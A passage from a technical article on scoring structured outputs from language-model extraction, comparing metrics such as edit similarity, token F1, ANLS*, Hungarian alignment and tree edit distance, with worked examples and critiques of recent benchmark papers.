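Dates have the same problem. If the correct value is "31.12.2023", the output "31.12.2022" scores 0.90 because it is one edit away, even though it is a year off. Peer and colleagues report 0.58 for the correct date in another format, printed as "31.Dec 2023". That string actually scores 0.64 (1 − 4/11). A score of 0.58 matches "31. Dec 2023", with a space after the full stop (1 − 5/12), so the space was probably lost in print. With either string, the correct date scores about 0.3 lower than the date with the wrong year.

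Numbers have the same problem, because ANLS compares them as strings. Peer and colleagues show that 0.199999999 scores 0 against a gold answer of 0.2. They list this and the date among the metric's edge cases, and say they kept such behaviour so that new scores stay consistent with older versions of ANLS.

### Substrings and embeddings

Some scorers, such as partial ratio, don't penalize added text. Partial ratio compares the shorter of two strings with every stretch of the same length in the longer one and keeps the best similarity. "Blue Door" appears whole inside "The Blue Door", so the score is 1, and it would also be 1 if the model had returned a whole paragraph containing "Blue Door". This is useful when models give wordy answers, but it can give wrong answers full credit when the gold answer is short. If the party size is "4", outputs of "14" and "2024" both score 1.

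Embedding similarity is an attempt to compare meanings. An embedding model turns each string into a vector, a list of numbers, and has learned to give similar vectors to strings that appear in similar contexts. The score is usually the cosine of the angle between the two vectors *a* and *b*:

cosine similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

Cosine similarity equals 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. It is the only automatic measure so far with much chance of matching "four" with "4" without a hand-written rule. But "four" and "five" also appear in similar contexts, as do Medellín and Cali, so a high score may mean only that two values are of the same kind. That doesn't help much in slot filling, where a wrong party size is nearly always another number and a wrong city is nearly always another city. The scores also depend on the embedding model, so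 a threshold that works with one may fail with another.

### Six pairs under four measures

The table compares six pairs of values. Exact match ignores case, punctuation and articles, while the other columns ignore only case. Partial ratio applies the edit similarity defined above to each stretch. Software libraries often use a slightly different formula, which would change some of the partial ratio figures. Embedding similarity is missing because it has no fixed value for a pair.

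| Gold answer | Output | Same meaning? | Exact match | Token F1 | Edit similarity with cut-off | Partial ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Door | The Blue Door | yes | 1 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| four | 4 | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 31.12.2023 | 31. Dec 2023 | yes | 0 | 0 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| Blue Door | Blue Floor | no | 0 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 31.12.2023 | 31.12.2022 | no | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
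| refundable | not refundable | no | 0 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 1.00 |

Under edit similarity, all three wrong values score higher than all three right ones. Using a threshold to turn the score into a yes-or-no lenient match doesn't help, because any threshold low enough to accept "The Blue Door" also accepts the wrong restaurant, the wrong year and the wrong refund policy. Token F1 does a little better, because a threshold of 0.70 would separate "The Blue Door" from the wrong values, but it would still reject the other two right ones. Lightly normalised exact match makes two mistakes in six, rejecting a correct value both times.

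These pairs are deliberately difficult cases. Many wrong outputs look nothing like the gold answer, and all four measures agree on those. How much the difficult cases distort the scores depends on how often they occur, which varies by slot.

### Numbers, identifiers, units and negation

Under edit similarity, the penalty for one wrong character depends on the length of the string, not on how much the error matters. Answering "8" instead of "7" scores 0, but the same mistake in "8 pm" for "7 pm" scores 0.75. With amounts of money, the measure can give a wrong answer a high score and a correct one zero. If the gold answer is "$1,000.00", an output of "$7,000.00" scores 0.89, while "1000" scores 0 because its similarity of 0.44 is below the cut-off.

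Identifiers are worse because they are long and every character matters. Suppose the gold answer is a card number printed as four groups of four digits, which is 19 characters with the spaces. The right number without the spaces scores 0.84, and a number with one wrong digit scores 0.95. Token F1 gives 0 to the right number, because it is now a single word, and 0.75 to the wrong one, because three of the four groups match. Partial credit makes no sense for a slot like this. The scorer should remove the spaces and then require an exact match.

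A unit of one or two characters can change a value a thousandfold. Against a gold dose of "10 mg", the output "10 g" has an edit similarity of 0.80 and a token F1 of 0.50. The output "0.01 g" is the same dose but scores 0 under edit similarity, because it needs four edits in six characters.

Negation is a problem mainly in slots that hold phrases or sentences, such as the terms of a contract. A missing "not" lowers token F1 less as the phrase gets longer, and dropping it from a ten-word clause still leaves a score of 18/19, or 0.95. Partial ratio gives "refundable" and "not refundable" full marks because one contains the other, and an embedding model may well put them close together because they concern the same subject. Under position-based scoring, a tagger that marks only "refundable" in "not refundable" earns half credit for an overlapping span.

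SLU-F1, a metric for spoken requests, combines word and character comparisons. It can't solve the problem either, because neither comparison uses what the string stands for.

### Normalisation and lists of accepted answers

The alternative is to interpret the values before comparing them. A scorer that parses dates treats "31. Dec 2023" and "31.12.2023" as the same day, and 31.12.2022 as a different one. A scorer that converts doses to milligrams accepts "0.01 g" for "10 mg" and rejects "10 g". For measured numbers, a scorer can allow a small tolerance so that 0.199999999 matches 0.2. The result is usually yes or no, but it can be graded if the task requires it, for example by the number of days between two dates.

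The booking shows how much this matters. The model's four outputs were "The Blue Door", "4", "2027-03-12" and "7 pm", all of them right.

| Scoring rule | Mean score over the four slots |
|---|---|
| String equality | 0.25 |
| Edit similarity with 0.5 cut-off | 0.42 |
| Token F1 | 0.45 |
| Exact match without case, punctuation and articles | 0.50 |
| Exact match after interpreting numbers and dates | 1.00 |

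Dropping the word "the" recovers more than either kind of partial credit does, and interpreting the values recovers everything.

Interpreting values before comparing them can also cause scoring errors. "03/04/2027" is 3 April in London and 4 March in New York, and a normaliser that uses the wrong format will reject a right date or accept a wrong one. Someone also has to write a rule for each type of slot, which is practical for dates, amounts and identifiers but harder for names, because no rule can establish that a group called the "Army of National Liberation" is also called "ELN".

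For names, annotators can list the accepted answers instead. The MUC-3 key, for example, offered both "PEASANTS" and "OLD PEASANTS" for the same group of victims. A list contains only the variations its author thought of, so it can include "The Blue Door" and exclude "Blue Floor", but it can also miss correct answers. The MUC-3 organisers tried to supply every good alternative and still needed people to judge the remaining answers, a task a second language model might do today.

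ANLS combines the two ideas by comparing an output with each accepted answer and keeping the best score. If the accepted answers are "Hello" and "World", the output "Wolrd" gets 0.60. This tolerates misspellings that the list doesn't include, but each added answer is another string that a wrong output can get credit for resembling. The tradeoff is reasonable for names from scanned pages, where garbled letters are common and nearly identical names are rare. On a list of patients or drugs, where many names differ by only a letter or two, the same tolerance gives credit for the wrong patient or drug.

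## Partial credit for lists and nested records

An invoice may have forty lines, each with a product, a quantity and a price. Before a scorer can compare these values, it has to pair each line of the output with a line of the gold answer, a step researchers call alignment.

Many of these records are in JSON, a text format for named fields, lists, and nested records. Named fields need no alignment, because a scorer can look up "total" in both records wherever it appears. Invoice lines have no names, so the scorer must pair them another way.

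### Comparing by position

The simplest way to score a list is to compare the model's first line with the first line of the reference, the second with the second, and so on. Suppose an invoice lists a stapler, white paper, blue paper and toner, and a model copies the last three lines correctly but skips the stapler. The scorer then compares the stapler in the reference with the model's white paper, white paper with blue paper, and blue paper with toner, and has nothing to compare with the toner in the reference. The model gets 0 out of 4. If it had skipped the toner instead, it would have got 3 out of 4.

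Position matters when a program will look values up by row number. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore include row and column positions when they score tables in *Structure-BiEval*, accepting that this penalises harmless reordering. On most invoices, though, the order of the lines doesn't matter.

### The best one-to-one pairing

A scorer can instead compare every gold line with every output line and keep the pairing with the highest total similarity. Suppose a model misreads parts of this invoice:

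| | Product | Quantity | Price | Delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | White paper | 10 | 4.50 | 3 May |
| Gold | Blue paper | 10 | 5.20 | 3 May |
| Gold | Toner | 2 | 65.00 | 9 May |
| Output | Blue pager | 10 | 4.50 | 3 May |
| Output | White paper | 1 | 4.50 | 8 May |
| Output | Toner | 2 | 65.00 | 9 May |

If the similarity of two lines is the share of their four fields that are equal, the comparisons give this matrix:

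| Gold line | Output "Blue pager" | Output "White paper" | Output "Toner" |
|---|---|---|---|
| White paper | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Blue paper | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Toner | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

A greedy scorer repeatedly picks the highest-scoring pair still available. It pairs toner with toner, then the white paper in the gold list with "Blue pager". That leaves the blue paper with an output that has nothing in common with it, for a total of 1.75. A human reader would instead pair white paper with white paper and blue paper with "Blue pager", which gives 2.00. *Object Aligner* (2026) points out that DeepDiff, a common tool for comparing JSON records, pairs list items greedily.

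The Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing without trying them all, which matters because there are 3.6 million ways to pair ten lines with ten others. It works with costs, here 1 minus the similarity. It subtracts the smallest number in each row from that row, then does the same for each column:

| Gold line | Costs | After the row step | After the column step |
|---|---|---|---|
| White paper | 0.25, 0.50, 1 | 0, 0.25, 0.75 | 0, 0, 0.75 |
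| Blue paper | 0.50, 1, 1 | 0, 0.50, 0.50 | 0, 0.25, 0.50 |
| Toner | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 0.75, 0 |

Every complete pairing uses exactly one number from each row and each column. Subtracting a constant from a row or column therefore lowers every pairing's total by the same amount and doesn't change which pairing has the lowest total. No number is now below zero, so a complete pairing made up only of zeros must have the lowest total. Here, that pairing matches white paper with "White paper", blue paper with "Blue pager", and toner with toner. When the zeros don't yet form a complete pairing, the algorithm makes more adjustments of the same kind until they do.

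The scorer computes F1 using the total similarity in place of the number of matches, which gives 2 × 2.00 / (3 + 3), or 0.67. If the invoice also had a stapler that the model missed, that line would stay unpaired and F1 would be 2 × 2.00 / (4 + 3), or 0.57, wherever the stapler appeared in the list.

The highest-scoring pairing can be wrong. If the model omits the stapler and invents a line for pens with the same quantity and delivery date, the algorithm pairs the pens with the stapler and awards 0.50. A scorer can guard against this by rejecting pairs below a minimum similarity or by pairing only lines whose products match.

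### Similarity, matching and normalisation

In *A Unified View of Evaluation Metrics for Structured Prediction*, Chen, Gantt and colleagues (2023) derive many extraction metrics from the same three components: a measure of similarity between parts, a constraint on how the parts may pair up, and a way to normalise the total similarity.

A similarity φ(x, y) is a number from 0 to 1, and equals 1 when an object is compared with itself. The simplest is equality, which gives 1 or 0. The similarity of two records can be the product of the similarities of their fields, so a single wrong field reduces it to 0.

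The matching constraint says which pairings the scorer may use. For an output P and a gold answer R, the scorer looks for the allowed pairing M with the highest total:

Σ(P, R) = max over M of the sum of φ(u, v) for all pairs (u, v) in M

Normalisation turns this total into a score between 0 and 1:

precision = Σ(P, R) / Σ(P, P)

recall = Σ(P, R) / Σ(R, R)

Jaccard similarity = Σ(P, R) / (Σ(P, P) + Σ(R, R) − Σ(P, R))

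F1 combines precision and recall as before. On the three-line invoice, Σ(P, R) is 2, while Σ(P, P) and Σ(R, R) are both 3, so F1 is 0.67 and the Jaccard similarity is 0.50. If the scorer multiplies the field similarities instead of averaging them, only the toner line counts, so F1 falls to 0.33 and the Jaccard similarity to 0.20. All four scores for this output are defensible, and all four use the same string comparison.

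The matching constraint matters most when a system outputs the same item more than once. Under one-to-one matching, a model that lists the toner three times gets credit once, and the two duplicates lower its precision. If several outputs may match the same gold item, all three earn credit. This looser rule is appropriate when, for example, a system returns single mentions of a person ("Ruiz", "the mayor") and the gold answer groups all the mentions together.

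For lists whose order matters, the scorer can forbid matched pairs that cross, so it may skip items but must keep them in order. Comparing 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 with 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 this way gives three matches, whereas comparing them by position gives one.

The same method works for nested records, because the similarity of two parts can itself be computed this way. For example, the scorer for the fourth Message Understanding Conference paired templates of the same type to maximize the credit for their slot values, some of which could earn half credit. It then computed F1 from the total.

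Setting metrics out like this also makes odd choices easier to see. CEAF-REE, for example, gives a predicted entity full credit if all its mentions belong to the gold entity, and no credit otherwise. A system that finds only one of five mentions gets full credit, while a system that finds all five and adds a wrong one gets none. Chen and colleagues consider this too harsh for most purposes and suggest graded similarities instead.

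### ANLS*

ANLS*, the metric from Peer and colleagues, applies one rule to a record of any shape. It treats the gold answer g and the output p as trees whose leaves are single values, and divides a score s by a length l:

ANLS*(g, p) = s(g, p) / l(g, p)

s and l are defined recursively, so their values for a list or a dictionary (a set of named fields) depend on their values for its parts.

| What the scorer compares | Score s | Length l |
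|---|---|---|
| Two strings | Edit similarity, or 0 if it is below 0.5 | 1 |
| Two empty values | 1 | 1 |
| A set of accepted alternatives with an output | s for the best alternative | l for the same alternative |
| Two lists | Sum of s over the pairs that the Hungarian algorithm finds | Sum of l over those pairs, plus the leaves of all unpaired items |
| Two dictionaries | Sum of s over the fields they share | Sum of l over those fields, plus the leaves of fields that only one of them has |
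| Two different types, such as a string and a list | 0 | Number of leaves in the larger |

Suppose the gold record for an invoice has a supplier, a total, a due date and a list of two products. The model misspells the supplier, leaves out the due date, gives the products in reverse order, and adds a currency that the gold record doesn't have.

| Field | Gold answer | Output | s | l |
|---|---|---|---|---|
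| Supplier | Hill Paper | Hill Papers | 0.91 | 1 |
| Total | 84.00 | 84.00 | 1 | 1 |
| Products | paper, toner | toner, paper | 2 | 2 |
| Due date | 12 April | (missing) | 0 | 1 |
| Currency | (not in the gold record) | USD | 0 | 1 |
| Whole record | | | 3.91 | 6 |

The score is 3.91/6, or 0.65. Without the invented currency it would be 3.91/5, or 0.78.

A wrong due date that looks nothing like "12 April" would get the same score as the missing one, since both add 0 to s and 1 to l. Peer and colleagues acknowledge this among the metric's edge cases. If the gold record has a value for a field, a wrong guess never scores lower than a blank under ANLS*, though it can under F1, and the guess may earn partial credit if it resembles the gold value.

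Another edge case arises because the software supports older datasets, which store accepted alternatives as lists. If the gold answer is a list of "Hello" and "World", a predicted list containing only "Hello" scores 0.5, but the bare string "Hello" scores 1 because the software treats the gold list as alternatives when the prediction is a string.

Every leaf has the same weight. An invoice with 40 lines of four fields each, plus a supplier, a number, a date and a total, has 164 leaves. A wrong total lowers the score by 0.6 percentage points, as much as a wrong quantity on one line.

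### ExtractBench and rules for each field

ANLS* also compares all values in the same way, although a misspelled supplier name may be harmless and a misspelled account number is not. In *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026), the schema, a formal description of the fields an output should have, also specifies how to score each field. An identifier must equal the gold answer, an amount may differ by a small margin such as 0.1%, and a language model judges whether a name is equivalent in meaning. A language model also aligns the lists, returning the matched pairs and any unmatched gold items and outputs.

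The scorer distinguishes a field that has a value, a field that is explicitly empty (null) and a field that is missing from the output. The error is an omission if the gold record has a value and the output lacks the field, and an invented value if the gold field is null and the output fills it. These errors have different consequences. A clerk can look up a missing due date, but an invented one may trigger a payment on the wrong day.

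The benchmark, published in February 2026, has 35 PDF documents (2,076 pages), five schemas and 12,867 gold values, which took annotators 67.9 hours to produce. Ferguson and colleagues tested six models: GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Pro, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. An output was valid if it parsed as JSON and followed the schema. The pass rate is the share of schema fields that met the scoring rule for that field, with every field of an invalid output counted as failed.

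| Documents | Fields in the schema | Valid outputs | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit agreements | 13 | 67% | 56.3% |
| Research papers | 16 | 39% | 20.8% |
| Résumés | 31 | 62% | 18.4% |
| Sports results | 12 | 90% | 12.5% |
| Company financial reports | 369 | 0% | 0% |

Differences in wording can't explain these failures, because the scorer accepts equivalent wording where the schema allows it. On the financial reports, none of the 42 attempts produced valid output. In 19 of them the model returned nothing, and in 20 it put an extra comma before a closing bracket, which strict JSON parsers reject. Those 20 outputs scored zero because of their formatting, regardless of how many values were correct. Removing the extra commas might have made some or all of them scorable.

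The Claude models scored 0 on the credit agreements because their provider's interface rejected PDFs longer than 100 pages. The other four models passed 84% of the fields.

On the sports results, the models nearly always produced valid output, but only 12.5% of the fields passed. Ferguson and colleagues attribute the low pass rate to scoring each list as a whole, which penalised structural differences in the nested athlete records even when most of the individual values were right. The figure therefore reflects both real structural errors and a strict rule for lists, and it doesn't mean that seven out of eight values were wrong.

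Ferguson and colleagues also report 72.9% accuracy on valid outputs alone. They must have counted differently for that figure, because only 844 of the 1,874 schema fields in those outputs (45%) passed.

To prevent invalid output, all three providers offer a mode that forces the model to follow the schema as it writes. When Ferguson and colleagues repeated the experiment in this mode, the share of valid outputs fell from 51% to 37%, partly because all three providers rejected the résumé schema as unsupported. The share for financial reports stayed at 0%.

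Some newer systems cope better with long outputs. *ExtractBench* (Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues, 2026), which is unrelated to the other benchmark of that name, has 370 documents, and its longest list has 26,725 rows. It comes from LlamaIndex, which sells extraction software and whose own product ranked first. On documents of more than 50 pages, the coding agent Claude Code with Opus 4.8 reached an F1 of 88.1%, while Gemini 3.5 Flash, reading the document in a single call, reached 27.9%. LlamaIndex's *Introducing ExtractBench* reports that commercial models used in a single call had high precision on these documents but recall below 35%, meaning that most of the values they returned were correct but they left out most of the records.

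### Tree edit distance and STED

Another way to compare nested records is tree edit distance, which is the fewest node insertions, deletions and relabellings needed to turn one tree into the other. It can detect a right value in the wrong place, such as a customer's address attached to the supplier. Chen and colleagues note that it doesn't fit naturally into their account, because it counts edits to a structure instead of adding up matched parts.

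Papers also differ in how they convert edit distance to a score. In *Structure-BiEval*, Zhao and colleagues divide the distance by the number of nodes in the larger tree and subtract the result from 1. *LIFT* (2026), a paper on turning text into tables, also subtracts from 1 but divides by the total number of nodes in both trees. If two trees have ten nodes each and differ by five edits, the first formula gives 0.50 and the second gives 0.75.

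The usual version has two further weaknesses for extraction. It takes the order of branches into account, so swapping two invoice lines counts as edits. It also counts any changed value as one edit, whether the change is one letter or a different company. *LIFT* also tries weighting edits by the number of characters changed, but warns that a few long strings can then dominate the result.

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) introduce semantic tree edit distance (STED) in *STED and Consistency Scoring*. STED uses the Hungarian algorithm to match items at each level of the tree, so their order doesn't matter, and uses embeddings to judge how similar two field names or strings are. They designed it to measure whether a model answers consistently when asked repeatedly, but it can also compare an output with a gold record.

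One test of STED used altered copies of 75 JSON records. Replacing all the field names with synonyms lowered ordinary tree edit similarity to 0.76 and STED only to 0.86. Moving flat fields into nested groups lowered STED to 0. A score of 0 is reasonable if a program looks for each value at a fixed place, but harsh if a person only wants to read the values.

STED is much weaker at detecting wrong content. Records with paraphrased values scored 0.981 on average, and records whose values had changed in meaning scored 0.954. Wang and colleagues suggest that a threshold could separate the two groups, but scores in the second group had a standard deviation of 0.039, which is larger than the gap between the averages. As with single values, it is hard to tell a paraphrase from a change in meaning using embeddings.

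### Choices that move the score

Two scorers can use the same alignment and still disagree widely because of how they weight fields, treat nulls, set thresholds and take averages.

Field weights can change which system ranks higher. On the invoice with 164 leaves, one system might copy all 40 lines correctly but get the supplier, number, date and total wrong. Another might get those four fields right but drop five lines. If every leaf has equal weight and near matches get no credit, the first system scores 160/164, or 0.98, and the second 144/164, or 0.88. If the four main fields together count for half the score, the first scores 0.50 and the second 0.94. An accountant who pays invoices and a buyer who tracks prices could reasonably want different weights.

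Scoring rules differ on whether a system gets credit for correctly leaving a field blank. Zhang and colleagues treat a missing field as null and count a correct null as a right answer. ANLS* ignores dictionary fields that are null in both the prediction and the reference answer. On the earlier form with ten slots, Zhang and colleagues' rule would favour the program that returns nothing over the one that finds all three values but invents four others. ANLS* ranks them the other way, giving the first program 0 and the second 0.43.

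When a match depends on a threshold, a small difference between strings can decide whether an answer gets credit. In fields that use fuzzy matching, Ferguson and colleagues accept a string if its edit similarity is at least 0.8. That setting would accept "Blue Floor" for "Blue Door" and reject "The Blue Door". Nested records can combine several thresholds. SciREX, a benchmark of facts from machine-learning papers, accepts a mention if it overlaps the gold mention by more than half, an entity if more than half of its mentions match, and a four-part relation only if all four entities match. A small change in the first threshold can therefore decide whether the whole relation counts.

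The choice of average had a large effect on the headline result of Ferguson and colleagues' benchmark. The overall pass rate was 4.6% because they pooled all the schema fields, 84% of which come from financial reports. Averaging over the 35 documents gives 25.1%, and averaging over the five kinds of document gives 21.6%. All three figures use the same outputs and the same scoring rule for each field, and the six models rank in the same order under each.

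## Experiments that rescore the same outputs with string matching

Researchers can estimate how far exact match understates a model's performance by scoring its saved outputs twice, first by exact match and then by a looser string rule. The outputs don't change, so any difference in the score comes from the rule. Comparisons between published papers can't isolate this effect, because the models, prompts and data usually differ too.

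The looser rule normally accepts everything that exact match accepts, plus some outputs that exact match rejects, so rescoring can raise the score but not lower it. If the score rises, the model produced near misses, and somebody still has to read them to find out whether they were right.

### Soft matching for GPT-4

Han, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study on Information Extraction using Large Language Models*, tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 14 extraction tasks. (They are a different team from the one behind the Japanese clinical study.) Without worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4 scored far below the best trained systems on most tasks. When the researchers read its outputs, they noticed that it often returned a phrase that contained the annotated one or lay inside it, such as "The University of Michigan" for "University of Michigan". They wrote a soft-matching rule for such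 cases:

1. Compute the similarity between the predicted phrase and every annotated phrase in the sentence, as 2 × matching characters / total characters in both phrases.
2. Keep the annotated phrase with the highest similarity.
3. Reject the prediction unless one of the two phrases contains the other.
4. Accept it if the similarity is above 0.5.

If one phrase contains the other, the number of matching characters is the length of the shorter phrase, so the last step only requires the longer phrase to be less than three times as long as the shorter one. Han, Yang and colleagues give "commit fighting forces" for "fighting" and "move toward war" for "war" as examples of acceptable differences, but the first passes with a similarity of 0.53 while the second fails at 0.33. Their examples also include "Western Australia" for "Australia", which passes at 0.69 even though one is a state and the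 other a country. The rule would also accept "not refundable" for "refundable", at 0.83, although the two have opposite meanings.

They rescored GPT-4's outputs on one dataset for each of twelve tasks. The median gain was 8.5 points of F1, but it varied a great deal:

| Task | Exact match | Soft matching | Gain | Best trained system, exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions about a given product feature | 56.6 | 73.1 | 16.5 | 82.2 |
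| Pairs of feature and opinion | 38.2 | 53.7 | 15.5 | 69.1 |
| Participants in events | 29.4 | 41.2 | 11.8 | 73.5 |
| Relations between entities | 26.5 | 34.8 | 8.2 | 78.8 |
| Words that signal an event | 41.6 | 45.9 | 4.3 | 77.1 |
| Names in news (CoNLL-2003) | 72.3 | 74.3 | 2.0 | 94.6 |

Opinions gain the most from soft matching, probably because it is unclear where they begin and end. For example, an annotator marks "fast" and the model returns "super fast". Names in news have clearer boundaries, and GPT-4's errors there mostly involved labels. In a manual audit of its 1,948 errors on the CoNLL-2003 data, 1,027 involved a wrong or missing type, which soft matching can't fix. Manning had found the same pattern in a tagger on that dataset almost two decades earlier.

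The audit also counted "unannotated spans", phrases that GPT-4 returned but the annotators had not marked. These made up 12% of its errors on names in news, 34% on relations, 39% on words that signal an event and 48% on product features with their sentiment. Han, Yang and colleagues suspect that the annotations are incomplete, but they don't report how many of these phrases were correct. The category also seems to include near misses. On relations, the audit recorded no errors under "incorrect span offsets", yet soft matching raised the score on the same data by 8.2 points. An unannotated span may therefore be a value the annotators overlooked, a marked phrase with different boundaries or a plain mistake, so the percentages don't show what share of the "errors" were correct.

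### Trained systems gain too

Under soft matching, GPT-4 still scored below the best trained system on all twelve tasks. In extracting opinions about a given feature, the gap shrank from 25.6 points to 9.1. But Han, Yang and colleagues rescored only GPT-4's outputs and took the trained systems' exact-match scores from earlier papers. If the trained systems also produced near misses, the gap with soft matching applied to both would be wider than 9.1 points.

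Trained systems also seem to score higher under looser matching. *Bi-Directional Iterative Prompt-Tuning for Event Argument Extraction* (2022) rescored trained systems that find the participants in events, accepting any mention of the right person or thing instead of only the one the annotators had marked. Their F1 rose by 5 to 7 points. GPT-4 gained 11.8 points on the same kind of task under soft matching. The two rules differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but perhaps half of GPT-4's apparent catching up with trained systems would disappear if both were scored with a looser rule.

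Relaxed matching can raise scores much more for trained taggers. *Using Natural Language Processing to Identify Adverse Drug Events* reports results for BlueBERT, a model pretrained on biomedical text and then trained to tag drugs and symptoms in primary care records. In its best run, F1 rose from 0.524 under strict matching to 0.758 under relaxed matching. The score for drugs rose from 0.734 to 0.886, and the score for symptoms from 0.380 to 0.672. Drug names have fairly clear boundaries, but annotators must decide how much of "severe pain in the left knee" is the symptom. Training on annotated examples therefore doesn't eliminate boundary mismatches when the annotators' choices are hard to predict.

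The two taggers in the Japanese clinical study gained 0.072 and 0.038 under its containment rule, and eight fine-tuned language models gained between 0.034 and 0.043. The language models learned the annotators' boundaries from fine-tuning at least as well as the taggers did.

### Product attributes and the 737 rescued answers

In *Beyond Exact Match*, Dwivedi and Soni make the stronger claim that the choice of scoring rule matters more than the choice of model. They took 200 products from MAVE, a large set of product descriptions with annotated attributes, and asked GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash for each product's brand, color, size and material. Using four prompts per model, they collected 6,400 outputs. Their exact match ignored case and surrounding spaces. Their fuzzy rule accepted an output if its partial ratio, which ignores added text, was at least 80 out of 100.

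| | Exact match | Fuzzy match | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.496 | 0.617 | 0.121 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.513 | 0.622 | 0.109 |

The same outputs scored higher under fuzzy matching, and the gains were over twenty times the 0.005 difference between the models under that metric. Dwivedi and Soni conclude that nearly a quarter of the exact-match failures were "semantically correct" and recommend fuzzy matching as the standard.

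Exact match rejected 3,172 outputs, and fuzzy matching accepted 737 of them, or 23.2%. Dwivedi and Soni define this share as the probability that a rejected output is semantically correct. Under that definition, the probability depends on how lenient the fuzzy rule is. A more lenient rule would raise it, and a rule that accepted every output would raise it to 100%.

They also cite Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, which was 0.769 between the two rules, as evidence that fuzzy matching recognises real variants instead of adding noise. But fuzzy matching accepts every exact match, so the two rules can disagree only about the outputs it adds, and kappa then depends only on how many outputs each rule accepts. Kappa would still have been 0.769 if the fuzzy rule had added 737 exact-match failures chosen at random.

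Reading the answers gives better evidence. Dwivedi and Soni inspected 50 of the 737 and judged all 50 correct. They call these cases representative but don't say they drew them at random. Even if they did, 50 correct answers out of 50 would be compatible with an error rate of up to about 6%. Their published examples also suggest a generous standard. "Queen size" for "Queen" and "100% cotton" for "Cotton" are hard to object to, but "Purple and silver" for "Purple" is less clear, since one of their prompts defines color as the product's primary color. It scores 100 because it contains the word "Purple", and "Purple and green" would score 100 for the same product. They also read none of the 2,435 outputs that both rules rejected, which would include any correct values worded quite differently.

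Whether a correct answer passes can depend on how the software implements "partial ratio". In one of the paper's examples, the output "16.9 fl oz" for "16.9 oz" has a reported similarity of 83, which passes. By the paper's own formula it should be 71, which fails. The higher figure appears to come from the software library they used, which also tries shorter stretches of text.

Averaged over the two models, the reported F1 scores also agree to within a thousandth with the share of outputs that each rule accepted. Both rules count two blanks as a match, so the scores seem to include credit for attributes that were correctly left empty, which the paper's F1 formula excludes. An F1 pooled over filled attributes alone would still have shown a gain at least as large, because the same 737 outputs would be a larger share of a smaller total.

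### Does the scoring rule matter more than the model?

*Beyond Exact Match* reports in its abstract that the scoring rule had about five times the effect of the model, but in its body the figure is about 23 times. The body's arithmetic is correct (0.121 / 0.0053 = 22.8), but the ratio depends on the scoring rule. Under exact match the two models were 0.017 apart, which makes the ratio about 7. The ratio also depends on which models were compared. Both were inexpensive and similar in ability, and a much weaker or stronger model would have made model choice look more important.

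In the Japanese clinical study, by contrast, the scoring rule mattered less than fine-tuning or the limit on output length. Fine-tuning raised the relaxed F1 of MedGemma-27B, the best prompted model, from 0.337 to 0.908. For the eight larger fine-tuned models, raising the output limit from 900 tokens to a few thousand added between 0.063 and 0.085 to relaxed F1, compared with about 0.04 for the scoring rule. The shorter limit had cut off long lists of entities, and raising it moved all eight models from behind the taggers to ahead of them.

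In Dwivedi and Soni's data, adding three worked examples to the prompt raised Gemini's exact-match score by 0.063, from 0.493 to 0.556, but raised its fuzzy score by only 0.021. If fuzzy matching roughly measures whether the meaning is right here, about two thirds of the exact-match gain came from writing values more like the annotators do. A team that tunes its prompts by exact match could therefore spend much of its effort teaching the model a format. The examples made no noticeable difference to GPT-4o-mini under either rule.

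### Moving the threshold

Researchers often choose a threshold with little evidence. Han, Yang and colleagues chose 0.5 because accepting or rejecting a phrase is a yes-or-no decision, but a similarity of 0.5 does not mean a 50% chance of being right. Dwivedi and Soni used 80, following common practice, and left other values to future work. Pall (2026), in *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation*, chose 0.72 after inspecting 20 borderline answers and checked it against 0.65 and 0.80.

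Two papers from 2026 show what happens when the threshold moves. *Applicability Condition Extraction for Therapeutic Drug-Disease Relations* (2026) is about finding the conditions under which a drug suits a disease, such as a dose. It compares two ways of fine-tuning the same small model, Gemma3-4B, and reports F1 at five thresholds:

| Similarity threshold | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
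| Standard fine-tuning | 64.3 | 61.7 | 57.5 | 55.1 | 51.4 |
| The paper's own method | 68.9 | 67.3 | 63.2 | 60.5 | 56.3 |

Each system loses about 13 points between the loosest threshold and the strictest, while the gap between the systems stays between 4.6 and 5.7 points. The choice of threshold therefore has little effect on the comparison between the methods, but neither system has a single "true" score. The scores also fall steadily, with no range of thresholds over which they hardly move. Such a range would exist if right answers were all very similar to the gold answer and wrong ones all very different, and any threshold within it would do.

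The paper chooses 0.5 and defends it with an example. If the annotators marked "titrated to 50 mg once daily" and the model returns "50 mg once daily", exact match gives no credit for a mostly correct dose. That objection is fair, but "titrated" means that the doctor adjusts the dose step by step, so a patient who starts on the full dose gets a different treatment. Whether the shorter answer deserves credit depends on how it will be used.

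*Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026) compares a prompted model with one that had further training, which makes it a harder test of whether rankings stay the same after rescoring. The task is to extract what two texts share, where they conflict and what only one of them contains. The scorer accepts an output if its ROUGE-L score reaches a threshold. ROUGE-L measures how many words the output shares with the gold answer in the same order.

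| | Gemma-4-31B, prompted, at 0.60 | at 0.90 | Qwen-3-8B, fine-tuned, at 0.60 | at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared content | 61.1 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 54.2 |
| Conflicts | 48.6 | 44.8 | 50.8 | 46.6 |
| Only in text A | 75.6 | 72.6 | 79.3 | 76.1 |
| Only in text B | 76.8 | 74.0 | 81.5 | 78.7 |

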